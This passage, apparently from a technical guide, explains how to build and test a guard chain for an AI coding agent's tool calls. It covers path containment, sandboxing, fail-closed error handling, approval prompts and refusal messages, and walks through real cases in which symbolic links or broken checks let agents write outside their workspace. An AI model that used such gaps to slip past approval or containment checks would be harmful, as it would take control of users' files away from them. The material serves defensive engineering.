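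The first condition in `require_plain_file` rejects devices and named pipes. Opening a named pipe, which passes data between programs, can make the tool wait forever, so the tool should open files in non-blocking mode and then check their type.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A handle protects only the code that uses it. In the example agent, `show_history` passes a path to git, which does its own lookup to open it. The test code behind `run_tests` can open any file. docs.rs' *cap-std 0.1.0* describes the same limit in a Rust library, which protects cooperative code from malicious paths but isn't a sandbox for untrusted code, because that code can call the ordinary file functions instead.

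A sandbox limits the whole process. The team tells the operating system which directories a process and its descendants may use, and the system enforces this on every file they open, whether or not a tool call mentioned it. The two approaches differ much as the Unix call `chroot` and the `openat2` flag `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` do. `chroot` permanently changes what a process sees as the top of the file system, while the flag does so for a single lookup.

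The sandbox is less precise than the guard chain. If `write_file` and `run_tests` run in the same process, it can't let only `write_file` change a configuration file. It also can't link an access to the call that caused it, so it can't give the model a reason for a refusal. A team that runs commands or tests needs a sandbox for them and should keep the guard chain for decisions about individual calls.

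Combining the two can create a new gap if only some of the tools run in the sandbox. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a copy of a security advisory, describes such a fault. Sandboxed processes could create links to places outside the workspace, and Claude Code's own file tool, which ran outside the sandbox, followed those links when writing files. CodeAnt AI's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a related fault on macOS, in which a gap between check and use involving a parent directory let edits past two controls that each worked correctly alone.

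The sandbox limited what the first process could write, but the second process had more rights and trusted a directory that the first could change. The team can run the file tools in the same sandbox as the commands, or have the tools open files relative to a directory handle.

### Every path in the call

The check has to cover every path that a call can affect, including the source and destination of a move and the target of any link that a tool creates. Some of these paths aren't separate arguments. A patch is a single block of text that can describe changes to dozens of files, each with its own path, and an archive contains a path for each file it unpacks.

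A guard that looks for such paths with its own simplified parser can easily miss them. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by ahacker1, reports that in GitHub Copilot's patch tool, the check that triggers user confirmation covered the source of a rename but not its destination.

The dispatcher should instead parse the patch once into a list of operations, and both the guard and the tool should use that list:

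```python
def check_patch(operations):
    for op in operations:
        if op.kind not in {"add", "update", "delete", "rename"}:
            return REFUSE
        paths = [op.path]
        if op.kind == "rename":
            paths.append(op.new_path)
        if not all(is_contained(path) for path in paths):
            return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

Here `is_contained` stands for the canonical comparison in `check_path`. If somebody later adds a "copy" operation to the patch format, the guard rejects it until they add it to the guard too. The loop also finishes before the tool changes any files, so a patch with one bad path out of ten doesn't leave nine files changed.

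If the guard misses a destination, opening files relative to a handle still stops the tool from writing outside the workspace, because the operating system enforces the boundary on the actual operation. This doesn't protect paths inside the workspace that need approval, such as git's configuration. Protecting those depends entirely on the guard having a complete list.

### Showing the right path to the person who approves

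Many coding assistants ask the user to approve a write outside the workspace instead of refusing it. The approval prompt, the guard and the tool must then all use the same file. If the prompt shows the path the model supplied but the tool follows a link in that path, the tool changes a different file from the one the user approved.

The prompt should therefore show the canonical target, and it should make a target outside the workspace obvious:

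```text
Write to shared/notes.txt?
Actual file: /srv/agent/work_keys/notes.txt
This file is OUTSIDE the workspace.
```

The tool must not write anything before the user answers. Some products change the file first and offer to undo the change, but by then another program may already have read the new contents.

The file can also change while the user is reading the prompt. After approval, the tool can resolve the path again, open the file through the handle, and compare its device and inode numbers with those recorded before the prompt. If they differ, the tool should ask again. This is better than keeping the file open during the wait, because many text editors save by replacing the old file with a new one, and the approved change would then go to the old file and be lost. For a new file, the tool can use `O_EXCL`, which makes creation fail if anything with that name has appeared in the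 meantime, even a dangling link.

### The dispute over approval prompts in six assistants

On July 8, 2026, the security company Wiz published a test of six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that all six could follow a symbolic link in a repository and write to a file outside the workspace. The products differed in what the user saw:

| Product | What the user saw | Status at publication |
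|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Fixed on May 22 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option, after the write | Fixed on May 27 |
| Cursor | A proposed change that named the link | Fixed on June 5 |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | Report declined, current versions warn |

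In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the link's real target, but the prompt showed only the link's name. Resolving the path in ordinary code before displaying it would have avoided the misleading prompt, even without a better model.

These were demonstrations on test machines, and The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. It also notes that in May another company, Adversa AI, had published findings of the same pattern in six coding agents. Together, the two findings make it unlikely that the fault was just one vendor's mistake.

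Anthropic closed the report as outside its threat model. In its view, the user settles who is responsible by trusting the directory when starting Claude Code and then approving the edit. One reasonable argument for this is that a malicious project doesn't need a link to harm somebody who trusts it, because its build scripts and tests can run with that person's permissions. But Anthropic did fix another fault involving links. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes how Claude Code could read a file through a link even though the user had explicitly denied access to that file.

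Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information, so a user who approves an edit to a project file hasn't approved a change to a login file elsewhere. It calls this a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have the definitive answer, but it says most of the vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, though three of the six had shipped fixes by then and two more had acknowledged the reports.

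Trusting a folder is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers a separate set of reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined on the same grounds. Gal Weizman, who wrote up that research, objects that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. A folder can also change after the user trusts it. A user may trust a shared repository in March and receive a malicious link with an update in June, which leaves three months between the check and the use.

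It is reasonable to hold users responsible for what a folder contained when they trusted it. Their later approval of a write is a much weaker defence for Anthropic, because nobody can knowingly approve a write to a file that the approval prompt doesn't name. Resolving the path before showing it also takes little work.

The two companies' accounts of the timing don't quite match. Anthropic told Wiz that its link warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report, as part of Anthropic's own security work. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code. The early warning may not have covered the tested case, but the published details aren't enough to confirm this. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

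The warning may not have reached every version of the product. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news article from November, relays a researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still showed only the link's path in version 2.1.322, while the command-line tool showed the real target. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt itself is the safeguard and that the details it displays aren't part of the security control. The researcher asked why the extension requests approval for such links at all if trusting the folder already covers them. The article takes these claims from two other security outlets, so they are less certain than the findings Wiz published itself. The researcher advises users to run `realpath` on the displayed path before they approve, which works, though few people will do it for every prompt.

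## Refusing by default when a check fails or cannot finish

The guards for names, arguments and paths protect the agent only if they return a decision. A guard may instead crash on an unexpected value, run out of time, or lack its policy file. The dispatcher must then run or refuse the call without that decision. A guard chain fails closed if it refuses the call in this situation and fails open if it allows the call.

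Developers seldom choose to fail open. More often, somebody writes an error handler to keep the program running, as error handlers normally should, and the handler also lets the tool call run.

### Eight conditions without a verdict

| Condition | Result if the chain fails open | Result if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool | The dispatcher runs whatever function it finds under that name | Refusal that lists the permitted names |
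| Missing or empty policy | Every tool counts as permitted | Refusal of every call, or of the start-up itself |
| Malformed JSON | A lenient parser guesses the missing parts and the tool runs on the guess | Refusal with the parser's error message |
| Exception in the validator | The tool receives unchecked arguments | Refusal and a log entry |
| Error while resolving a path | The tool opens the unresolved path | Refusal |
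| Timeout | The call runs once the time is up | Refusal, and the dispatcher stops the guard |
| Input too large to analyse | The guard skips the call or checks only its beginning | Refusal that states the size limit |
| Approval needed, nobody present | The call runs without approval | Refusal, with the request saved for later |

Repairing malformed JSON can cause data loss. If the model's response reaches its length limit halfway through the `content` of a `write_file` call, a parser that closes the open string and brackets produces a valid object, which can pass the schema and the path guard. The tool then replaces a complete file with the first half of its new version.

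Most of the table needs only a small wrapper around each guard:

```python
def run_guard(guard, name, arguments, state):
    try:
        verdict = guard(name, arguments, state)
    except Exception:
        log.exception("guard %s failed", guard.__name__)
        return REFUSE
    return ALLOW if verdict is ALLOW else REFUSE
```

Catching every exception is safe here because the handler can only refuse the call. It's usually poor style because it hides bugs, but the log entry keeps them visible. The message to the model should distinguish a check that failed to complete from a forbidden call. A model that receives only "refused" may try several variants of a path when the cause is a crashed guard.

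The wrapper doesn't stop a guard that hangs, say on a slow regular expression. Python can't forcibly end a thread, so a dependable time limit requires running the guard in a separate process that the dispatcher can terminate. A time limit also makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is, so the chain may refuse a call it allowed a minute earlier. A cap on input size gives the same result every time, and a team should set one low enough that the guard rarely reaches its time limit.

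### The caught refusal in the MCP Filesystem server

Until July 2025 the MCP project's Filesystem server, whose prefix comparison also let in sibling directories, had an error handler that cancelled the server's own refusals. The fault has the identifier CVE-2025-53109. In outline, the code that Cymulate published works like this:

```text
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
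        raise "access denied"
    return real
on any error:                  # meant for files that don't exist yet
    parent = resolve(the directory that contains path)
    if parent is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an error
    return path                # still unresolved
```

The handler has a legitimate purpose, because a new file has no canonical path yet. But it catches every error, including the refusal that the function itself raised a few lines earlier. Suppose `notes.txt` in the workspace is a symbolic link to `/srv/deploy/settings.json`:

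1. `resolve` follows the link and correctly returns `/srv/deploy/settings.json`.
2. The comparison finds that this path is outside the workspace, and the function raises "access denied".
3. The handler catches the error and treats `notes.txt` as a new file.
4. The directory `/srv/agent/work` passes the check.
5. The function returns the path of the link, and the tool follows it out of the workspace.

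The function detected the link and correctly decided to deny access, but then discarded that decision. The handler also contains a second `try` block with the same weakness. If the parent directory is outside the allowed ones, the function raises "access denied" there too, and an inner handler catches it. This causes no harm because the inner handler raises its own error, but the user sees a message that the parent directory doesn't exist when the server actually refused access to it.

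In the corrected version, only a "not found" error may enter the recovery branch, and the comparison happens after it:

```text
try:
    real = resolve(path)
on "not found":
    real = resolve the nearest existing parent, then add the missing part
if real is outside the allowed directories:
    raise "access denied"
return real
```

The refusal is no longer inside a handler, and both branches go through the same comparison. Resolving a dangling link also produces "not found", so the recovery branch has to detect such links, as `canonical` does in the example agent's path guard.

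Python programmers can make the same mistake with a handler that looks narrow. `PermissionError` and `FileNotFoundError` are both subclasses of `OSError`. If a guard refuses a call by raising `PermissionError`, a surrounding handler for `OSError` will catch the refusal. The example agent's guards avoid this by returning `REFUSE` as an ordinary value, which exception handlers can't intercept.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists a severity of 9.6 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists 7.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. Cymulate demonstrated that writing outside the allowed directories could cause code to run the next time the user logged in.

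Both databases classify the fault as improper link resolution, which describes its effect. But a team reviewing its own code for this class of fault would check how the code resolves links, and this server resolved them correctly.

### Empty lists and null values

A policy can fail without any error at all if the program reads an empty list as "no restriction". The difference is a few characters in Python:

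```python
if allowed and name not in allowed:    # an empty list skips the check
    return REFUSE

if name not in allowed:                # an empty list refuses everything
    return REFUSE
```

A developer may add the extra test in the longer condition so that the program doesn't crash when nobody has configured a list. But a list can also be empty because someone misspelled a key in the configuration file or started the server without one of its environment variables. With the shorter condition, the guard refuses every call when the list is empty, and a missing list raises an exception that `run_guard` turns into a refusal.

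*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a framework that tests Java agents before release by comparing recorded tool calls with a set of expectations. It gives an empty list of allowed tools the permissive meaning, so the whitelist restricts nothing, although a separate list of forbidden tools still applies. This makes sense for a test, because a test case about the order of calls needn't mention every permitted tool. The same logic would be dangerous in a dispatcher, because an empty list would permit every tool that nobody had thought to forbid.

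The framework also checks a field against its permitted values only if the field isn't null. Gupta points out that a test has to require the field separately, and the check for required fields does reject null. If a team lists the permitted values but forgets to mark the field as required, null passes. If the example agent's schema worked this way, `write_file` could receive null as its `mode` and replace a file instead of adding to it. JSON Schema's `enum` rejects null unless the schema lists it.

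The guard chain itself can be empty. The dispatcher runs a call if no guard objects, so if a faulty import leaves `GUARDS` empty, the loop finishes immediately and every call runs. Mathematically, a statement about every member of an empty set is true. The program should check its policy once, before it accepts any calls:

```python
def check_policy(config, guards):
    tools = config["allowed_tools"]
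    if not isinstance(tools, list) or not tools:
        raise ValueError("allowed_tools must name at least one tool")
    if {g.__name__ for g in guards} != REQUIRED_GUARDS:
        raise ValueError("the guard chain is incomplete")
```

People notice an agent that refuses to start sooner than one that starts and refuses every call. A team that wants to permit everything can write that explicitly, with a value that nobody types by accident. If the agent reloads its policy while running and the new file is unreadable, keeping the old policy avoids an interruption, but the new file may have withdrawn a dangerous tool. It is safer to refuse calls until somebody repairs the file.

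Individual rules can also be broken. A broken allow rule usually permits nothing, but a broken deny rule may let through the calls it was meant to block. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, Claude Code ignores a rule that tries to allow all tools with a bare asterisk, so the calls still need approval. But it accepts a rule that denies the search tool `Grep` access to the directory `docs` and then never applies it, because only rules written for `Read` control where `Grep` may search. The agent can then search `docs` without causing an error, while the user believes the directory is off limits. If the path in a deny rule isn't a usable pattern, however, the rule still protects that exact path.

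### Guards that run as separate programs

Claude Code users can add their own guards as hooks, which are programs, web services or other checks that run at fixed points, such as before each tool call. A hook can fail in more ways than a function inside the dispatcher because the network may be down or the program may be missing.

By default, many of these failures let the call continue. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives `continue` as the default when a web-based hook fails, though since version 2.1.295 users can set `onFailure` to `block` instead. Execution also continues if a hook calls an MCP tool and the tool returns an error or its server isn't connected. All of these hooks have a default time limit of 600 seconds when they run before a tool call, so a hanging hook can delay the agent for ten minutes. Claude Code still applies its own rules after a hook fails, so the user loses only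 the additional check, but that may be the check a team relied on most.

Hooks that run as commands report their verdict through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. In Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, code 2 blocks the call and codes other than 0 and 2 count as errors that don't block it. A Python program that crashes exits with code 1, so a guard script with a bug would let the call continue. The script can prevent this by catching its own errors:

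```python
try:
    allowed = check(json.load(sys.stdin)) is ALLOW
except Exception:
    allowed = False
sys.exit(0 if allowed else 2)
```

This can't help if Python is missing, because the script never runs. In that case, the `onFailure` setting, which command hooks also accept, is the better protection.

### "Ask" as a third verdict

Some calls are neither safe enough to allow automatically nor bad enough to forbid, so many products add a third verdict, "ask", which leaves the decision to a person. The guard is still deterministic if the same call in the same state always leads to a question, even though the person's answer may vary.

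The chain then needs a rule for combining different verdicts. With the order allow < ask < refuse, it can take the strictest:

$$V(n, a, s) = \max_i \, g_i(n, a, s)$$

Claude Code follows a similar order. It checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules and finally its allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule doesn't take precedence. If a user forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud service and allows one harmless command that lists stored files, Claude Code refuses that command too. This makes exceptions awkward to write, because the user has to narrow the deny rule itself. In return, nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding an allow rule somewhere else. (A mod, a kind of plugin that runs inside Claude Code, can override a deny rule on machines that no organisation manages.)

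Errors also need a place in this order, and the safest choice is to treat each one as the strictest verdict the failed guard could have returned. That means refusing if the guard can refuse, while asking is enough if it can only allow or ask.

Claude Code runs a shell command without asking the user if it recognises the command as read-only. If it can't fully parse the command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user. That default is sound here because asking is the strictest result this check can give. When Claude Code can't determine where a path leads, for example because links in the path form a loop, its file tools refuse the operation.

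A guard that can't finish checking its deny rules needs to refuse the call rather than prompt the user, because the user can't tell from the prompt that a rule would have forbidden the call. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that Claude Code used to prompt the user instead of applying its deny rules when a command exceeded an analysis limit. Version 2.1.90 apparently fixed this. A guard with such a limit can often avoid the problem by applying its quick rules to the whole input before it starts the slower analysis.

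### Runs with nobody present

An approval request protects the system only if somebody can answer it. Suppose the example agent repairs failing tests every night, and the team requires approval for changes to the test configuration. If the agent proposes such a change at three in the morning and the program waits for an answer, the job hangs until somebody arrives. If a developer has made the program answer "yes" automatically to keep the job moving, "ask" has the same effect as "allow" for the very calls that the team considered risky.

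An unattended run must therefore turn the question into a refusal:

```python
def decide(verdicts, person_present):
    if not verdicts or any(v not in (ALLOW, ASK) for v in verdicts):
        return REFUSE
    if ASK in verdicts:
        return ASK if person_present else REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

This function requires `run_guard` to pass `ASK` through unchanged. `person_present` should come from the job's configuration. If the program instead guesses that nobody is present because no answer arrives, the agent loses time on every question.

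The program can explain in the refusal that the call needs approval and nobody is available, so that the model continues with other work. The program saves the request so somebody can review it in the morning. An approved request then has to go through the whole chain of checks again.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude Code, describes a mode called `dontAsk` that turns every permission prompt into a denial. The default mode also denies a call that needs approval if no rule, hook or developer-supplied function approves it. Neither mode is a complete whitelist, because calls that never need approval, such as reading files in the working directory, still run.

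The `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't remove the others, so developers can mistake it for a whitelist. With `dontAsk`, it comes close to being one, because an unlisted call that needs approval fails. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all prompts, it restricts almost nothing, so an agent whose `allowed_tools` contains only the file-reading tool can still write files and run shell commands. To block unwanted tools, the developer has to list them in `disallowed_tools`, which applies in every mode.

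### What a wrong refusal costs

Failing closed also means that a bug in a guard can block a legitimate call. To avoid this, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) chose to fail open in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which tested guards on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. If a guard raises an exception, their software records the error and runs the call anyway.

This concern is fair, because people write guards by hand and make mistakes. In a second test, with a simulated shop, Reddy and colleagues found that an encoding bug in their own guards had blocked corrected calls that the shop's tools would have accepted. Failing open wouldn't have prevented those refusals, because the guards had returned the wrong result rather than crashed. Failing open helps only when a guard fails visibly, and such failures are also the easiest to find and repair.

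A simple cost comparison shows when the choice makes sense. Let $C$ be the cost of refusing a harmless call, $H$ the cost of running a harmful one, and $p$ the probability that a call is harmful, given that the guard has failed on it. Refusing costs $(1-p)C$ on average and allowing costs $pH$. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

$$pH > (1-p)C \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a harmful call is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which perhaps wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the harmful call is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%.

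The value of $p$ depends only on the calls on which the guard fails, and these may be very different from the rest. A low overall rate of harmful calls, which for many agents may be far below one in a thousand, therefore does not by itself justify failing open. An adversary may be able to cause the error, because injected text can influence an argument's length, its characters and the path it names, and most of the conditions in the table depend on these.

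Take a million calls, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose the guard fails on 0.1% of the harmless ones. (All of these numbers are made up.) Failing closed then leads to about 1,000 wrongful refusals. The cost of failing open depends on how often the guard fails on harmful calls:

| Share of harmful calls on which the guard fails | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the same as for harmless calls | 100 | 1,000 |
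| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If errors strike at random, failing open causes a tenth of the expected loss of failing closed. If an attacker has found an input that reliably crashes the guard, failing open causes a hundred times the loss. The two policies cause equal losses when harmful calls trigger errors ten times as often as harmless ones, a ratio that a deliberate attacker can easily reach. Teams can rarely measure this ratio because they see few attacks, and a low ratio last month doesn't protect them from an attacker who discovers such an input today.

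Failing closed also limits how wrong the estimate can be. The disruption it causes depends on how often the guard fails on ordinary work, which the team can measure from the log and reduce by fixing the guard. An attacker who can crash the guard can still stop the agent from working. For most agents, that is much less harmful than letting the attacker choose which calls run unchecked, though a company that relies on an agent around the clock may disagree.

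### When failing open is defensible

A team can reasonably let a guard fail open if another mechanism enforces the same rule. If the example agent opens every file through a directory handle that can't leave the workspace, a crash in the path guard only removes a helpful error message. The same is true if the tool checks its own preconditions, as the tools in the simulated shop did. But the second mechanism has to cover the whole rule, and the directory handle doesn't protect files inside the workspace that need approval.

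Failing open is also defensible if the tool can do little harm, such as one that only searches public documentation or works on a copy of a database that the team deletes after each test. Reddy and colleagues ran their agent in a simulation, where a forbidden cancellation affects no real customers, so their choice was reasonable for the experiment but would be hard to justify for a real airline. They added guards because the booking tools carry out forbidden changes without any error, and a guard that fails open leaves the affected call with the same problem.

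Refusing a call is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. Suppose the example agent has a tool `stop_tests` that ends a test run. If a test is filling the disk and the guard for `stop_tests` crashes, refusing the call lets the test keep filling the disk. Tools that only stop an activity can often fail open, provided that stopping is safe at any moment, which may not be true of a database migration.

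A team can also run a new guard for a few weeks without letting it refuse calls, and compare its verdicts and errors with what the agent needed to do. The new guard offers no protection during that time, so the older guards have to stay in force. In all of these cases, the team should decide separately for each tool and record the decision in the configuration, where a reviewer can see it. The general error handler should keep refusing calls, because it also catches errors that nobody anticipated.

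## Assembling the chain and testing it

One dispatcher can run all of the example agent's checks. It takes the model's raw output through five stages, and a call that fails at any of them never reaches a tool:

```python
def parse(raw, session):                        # bytes -> Parsed
    if len(raw) > MAX_BYTES:
        return Refusal("too_large")
    body = json.loads(raw, object_pairs_hook=unique_fields)
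    return Parsed(name=body["name"], unchecked=body["input"])

def match_name(call, session):                  # Parsed -> Known
    tool = session.tools.get(call.name)
    return Known(tool, call.unchecked) if tool else Refusal("unknown_tool")

def validate(call, session):                    # Known -> Valid
    ok = call.tool.validator.is_valid(call.unchecked)
    return Valid(call.tool, fields=call.unchecked) if ok else Refusal("bad_fields")

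def contain(call, session):                     # Valid -> Contained
    paths = {f: canonical(call.fields[f]) for f in call.tool.path_fields}
    if any(os.path.commonpath([ROOT, p]) != ROOT for p in paths.values()):
        return Refusal("path_unavailable")
    return Contained(call.tool, call.fields, paths)

def open_files(call, session):                  # Contained -> Ready
    files = {f: open_beneath(os.path.relpath(p, ROOT), call.tool.flags)
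             for f, p in call.paths.items()}
    return Ready(call.tool, arguments={**call.fields, **files})

STAGES = [(parse, Parsed), (match_name, Known), (validate, Valid),
          (contain, Contained), (open_files, Ready)]

def handle(raw, session):
    value = raw
    for stage, expected in STAGES:
        try:
            value = run_limited(stage, value, session)
        except Exception as error:
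            value = Refusal("check_failed", error)
        if type(value) is not expected:
            return refuse(value, stage, session)
    log_start(value, session)
    result = value.tool.run(**value.arguments)
    log_end(result, session)
    return result
```

`run_limited` runs a stage with a time limit and raises an exception if the stage exceeds it. `refuse` logs and counts the refusal and builds the message for the model. `session.tools` holds the approved tools with their validators and path arguments. For tools from an MCP server, `match_name` should also check the definition's fingerprint. `open_files` needs a special case for `show_history` because git takes a path rather than an open file, so that tool still depends on a sandbox.

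### Why the stages come in this order

The first four stages each need the result of the one before. The schema depends on the tool, for example, and `canonical` needs a string of reasonable length without null characters. Opening comes last because it is the first step that can change anything, such as by creating a new file. A team that requires a person to approve some calls should ask for approval between `contain` and `open_files`, when the real target is known and nothing has been changed yet.

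Some developers add a fast text comparison before the slower path lookup, as Amolith and Shelley do for an agent's file tools in *Guard against symlink escape in workspace sandboxing*. The comparison can't let extra paths through, since a path has to pass both checks. But, like any text-only check, it wrongly rejects paths such as `docs/../../README.md`, and the time it saves is tiny next to the model's response time.

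Running `contain` first also allows paths with harmless symbolic links inside the workspace. `open_beneath` alone would reject them, because it rejects every symbolic link, but `contain` resolves the harmless ones and passes on a path without any. If `open_beneath` still finds a link, somebody has changed the directory since the check, and the call fails.

Each stage returns a new type of object with its own field names. If somebody deletes a stage from the list, or empties the list, the next step tries to read a field that doesn't exist, and no tool runs. The simple loop over `GUARDS`, by contrast, ran every call when the list was empty.

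The final `Ready` object holds an open file in place of the path. The file tools should use it through Python's `os.fdopen`, which accepts only a file handle. The ordinary `open` also accepts a path, so a programmer who passed it the model's original string by mistake would bypass the checks without an error. zeptoclaw, a Rust package with a similar workspace check, returns a `SafePath` type, which makes it harder to use an unchecked path by accident. But a `SafePath` still contains a path, so the file behind it can change before the tool opens it.

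### No second route to a tool

The chain doesn't protect a tool that can run without it, and developers can easily miss one tool among many. *fix(security): follow symlinks in workspace boundary check (#169)* (proyectoauraorg, 2026) added a helper function to Zoo Code, a coding assistant, to stop symbolic links from leading out of the workspace. Each tool had to call this function. A reviewer found several tools that still used the old check, and the contributor converted them. A later review found that the image tool checked where it saved its output but not which input image it read. The tool that applies code changes still had no boundary check after these reviews.

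The reviewer declined to merge the fix and asked instead for one central layer that gives a tool either a resolved path it may use or an error. With that design, a programmer who forgets the check has no path to use.

The agent must also be unable to change the chain. *Agenra* (2026) assumes that its call monitor and the code that runs the tools are both protected from modification. If the example agent's policy file were in `/srv/agent/work`, every stage would allow an ordinary `write_file` call that added a tool to the whitelist. The dispatcher's code, policy and log belong outside the workspace, under an account the agent can't use.

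### Ten calls through the chain

Suppose the workspace contains `shared`, the link to `/srv/agent/work_keys`, and a directory `private` that another account created and the agent's account can't enter.

| | Proposed call | Deciding stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file` on `tests/test_login.py` | Passes all five | Runs |
| 2 | `delete_file` on `tests/old.py` | Name | Refused |
| 3 | `Read_File` on `tests/test_login.py` | Name | Refused |
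| 4 | `write_file` on `notes.txt` without `mode` | Schema | Refused |
| 5 | `write_file` on `notes.txt` with an extra `root` field | Schema | Refused |
| 6 | `read_file` on `tests/../../work_keys/deploy.key` | Containment | Refused |
| 7 | `read_file` on `shared/deploy.key` | Containment | Refused |
| 8 | `write_file` on `tests/test_signup.py`, a new file | Passes all five | Runs |
| 9 | `read_file` on `private/log.txt` | Containment, through an error | Refused |
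| 10 | `write_file` on `tests/test_login.py`, which `run_tests` will execute | Passes all five | Runs |

It's better for the dispatcher to refuse call 3 and list the available tools than to correct the name itself, even though the intended tool was probably `read_file`. After a silent correction, the tool name in the log would not match the one in the model's call.

Call 8 passes because `canonical` also resolves files that don't exist yet. In call 9, `canonical` raises a permission error, and `handle` turns it into a refusal.

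Call 10 passes because its name, fields and path are all valid. The chain never checks what the new test does when it runs. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at this point see only the actions an agent declares, and here the agent will declare only `run_tests`.

### What a refusal should tell the model

A refusal must tell the agent that the call didn't run, or the agent may continue as if it had. A bare "refused" is enough for that, but a reason and a next step work better. The sample refusal in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes both a reason, that an email would leak sensitive data, and advice against sending to external addresses.

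*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reran 70 test cases with three kinds of refusal. The agent completed 42 of the users' tasks (60%) when the refusal gave a specific reason, 37 (about 53%) when it gave a generic message, and 35 (50%) when it gave no message. These counts are close enough that chance could explain much of the gap. Fewer agents triggered a second refusal when they got a reason (56%, compared with 70% for a generic message and 77% for no message).

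Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *LEANGUARD*, using five small to mid-sized Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. Their guard checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When the refusal named the violated rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Specific messages therefore seem to reduce pointless retries, but their effect on finished tasks is less certain.

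For the example agent, the messages could be:

| Stage | Message |
|---|---|
| Parsing | The call isn't valid JSON, repeats a field or exceeds 1 MB. |
| Name | Unknown tool. Available: `read_file`, `write_file`, `run_tests`, `show_history`. |
| Schema | `mode` is missing. It must be `replace` or `append`. |
| Containment | This path isn't available, however you write it. Use a relative path to a file in the workspace. |
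| Opening | The workspace has no file `tests/test_logn.py`. |

Refusal messages about paths need the most care. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent can infer that a protected file exists if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found". An agent under an attacker's influence could then pass that fact on in a call that looks harmless.

The example agent could leak in the same way. Suppose `notes.txt` in the workspace links to a file in `work_keys`. If that file exists, `contain` finds it outside the workspace. If it doesn't, `canonical` raises an error. The call is refused either way, but separate messages would reveal to the model whether the protected file exists. The containment stage should therefore use one message for every refusal and error, and record the real reason only in the log. Distinguishing a failed check from a forbidden call is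 normally more helpful, but here the words "however you write it" make the model less likely to try variants. Once a path has passed containment, the dispatcher can safely report that a file is missing, because the agent is allowed to list the workspace anyway.

Released tools differ in how much their path errors reveal. yoker, a Python package with guardrails for agent tools, uses one message for invalid and inaccessible paths and another for paths outside the permitted directories. zeptoclaw's error message includes the workspace's full path. The location is rarely a secret, but a model that sees an absolute path may start sending absolute paths, which the example's schema rejects. An older check in *fix(tools): enforce workspace path containment* printed only the path the model had supplied, which reveals nothing new.

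The `jsonschema` library includes the rejected value in its error text, so an error about `content` may contain an entire file. A message with only the field's name and its rule is shorter and works just as well.

Chinaei's own defence does much more than change the wording. His software links each refusal to the agent's next call and refuses that call too. He tested it on three attack scenarios and accepts that it will flag harmless calls. This seems too strict for an agent that is supposed to correct its mistakes, since the next call is usually the corrected one.

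### Limiting repeated attempts

A model that keeps trying after several refusals is either confused or being manipulated by someone else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a limit of three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, after which Claude Code stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Auto mode uses a second language model to judge risky calls instead of a guard chain, but the same limit would suit a guard chain.

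The dispatcher has to count refusals, since the model can't do so reliably. Counting them by target is also useful. The canonical path in the log shows that ten spellings of a path to `deploy.key` are ten attempts on one file. Questions to the user also need a limit, or an agent can wear down the person answering them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends a fixed budget and a rate limit for approval requests, although the evidence for this comes from simulated reviewers.

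A call that passes the chain should count against its quota when it starts, even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. Suppose a tool may send one message per task and the connection fails halfway. If the dispatcher counted only confirmed successes, the agent could send the message again. Sankar and colleagues therefore record each call before the tool runs, and `log_start` does the same here.

### Testing the chain

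The ten calls can become the first ten tests. Each should check both the deciding stage and the reason against the expected ones, because the verdict alone can hide a missing check. If somebody breaks `contain` so that it passes paths on without resolving them, `open_beneath` still refuses calls 6 and 7. A test that checks only for a refusal would pass even though the agent had lost one of its two protections.

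To find out whether the tests cover a stage, a team can replace it with a stand-in that performs no check and confirm that some test fails:

```python
def test_every_stage_matters():
    for stage, stand_in in PERMISSIVE.items():
        with replaced(stage, stand_in):
            outcomes = [outcome(case) for case in CASES]
        assert outcomes != EXPECTED, stage
```

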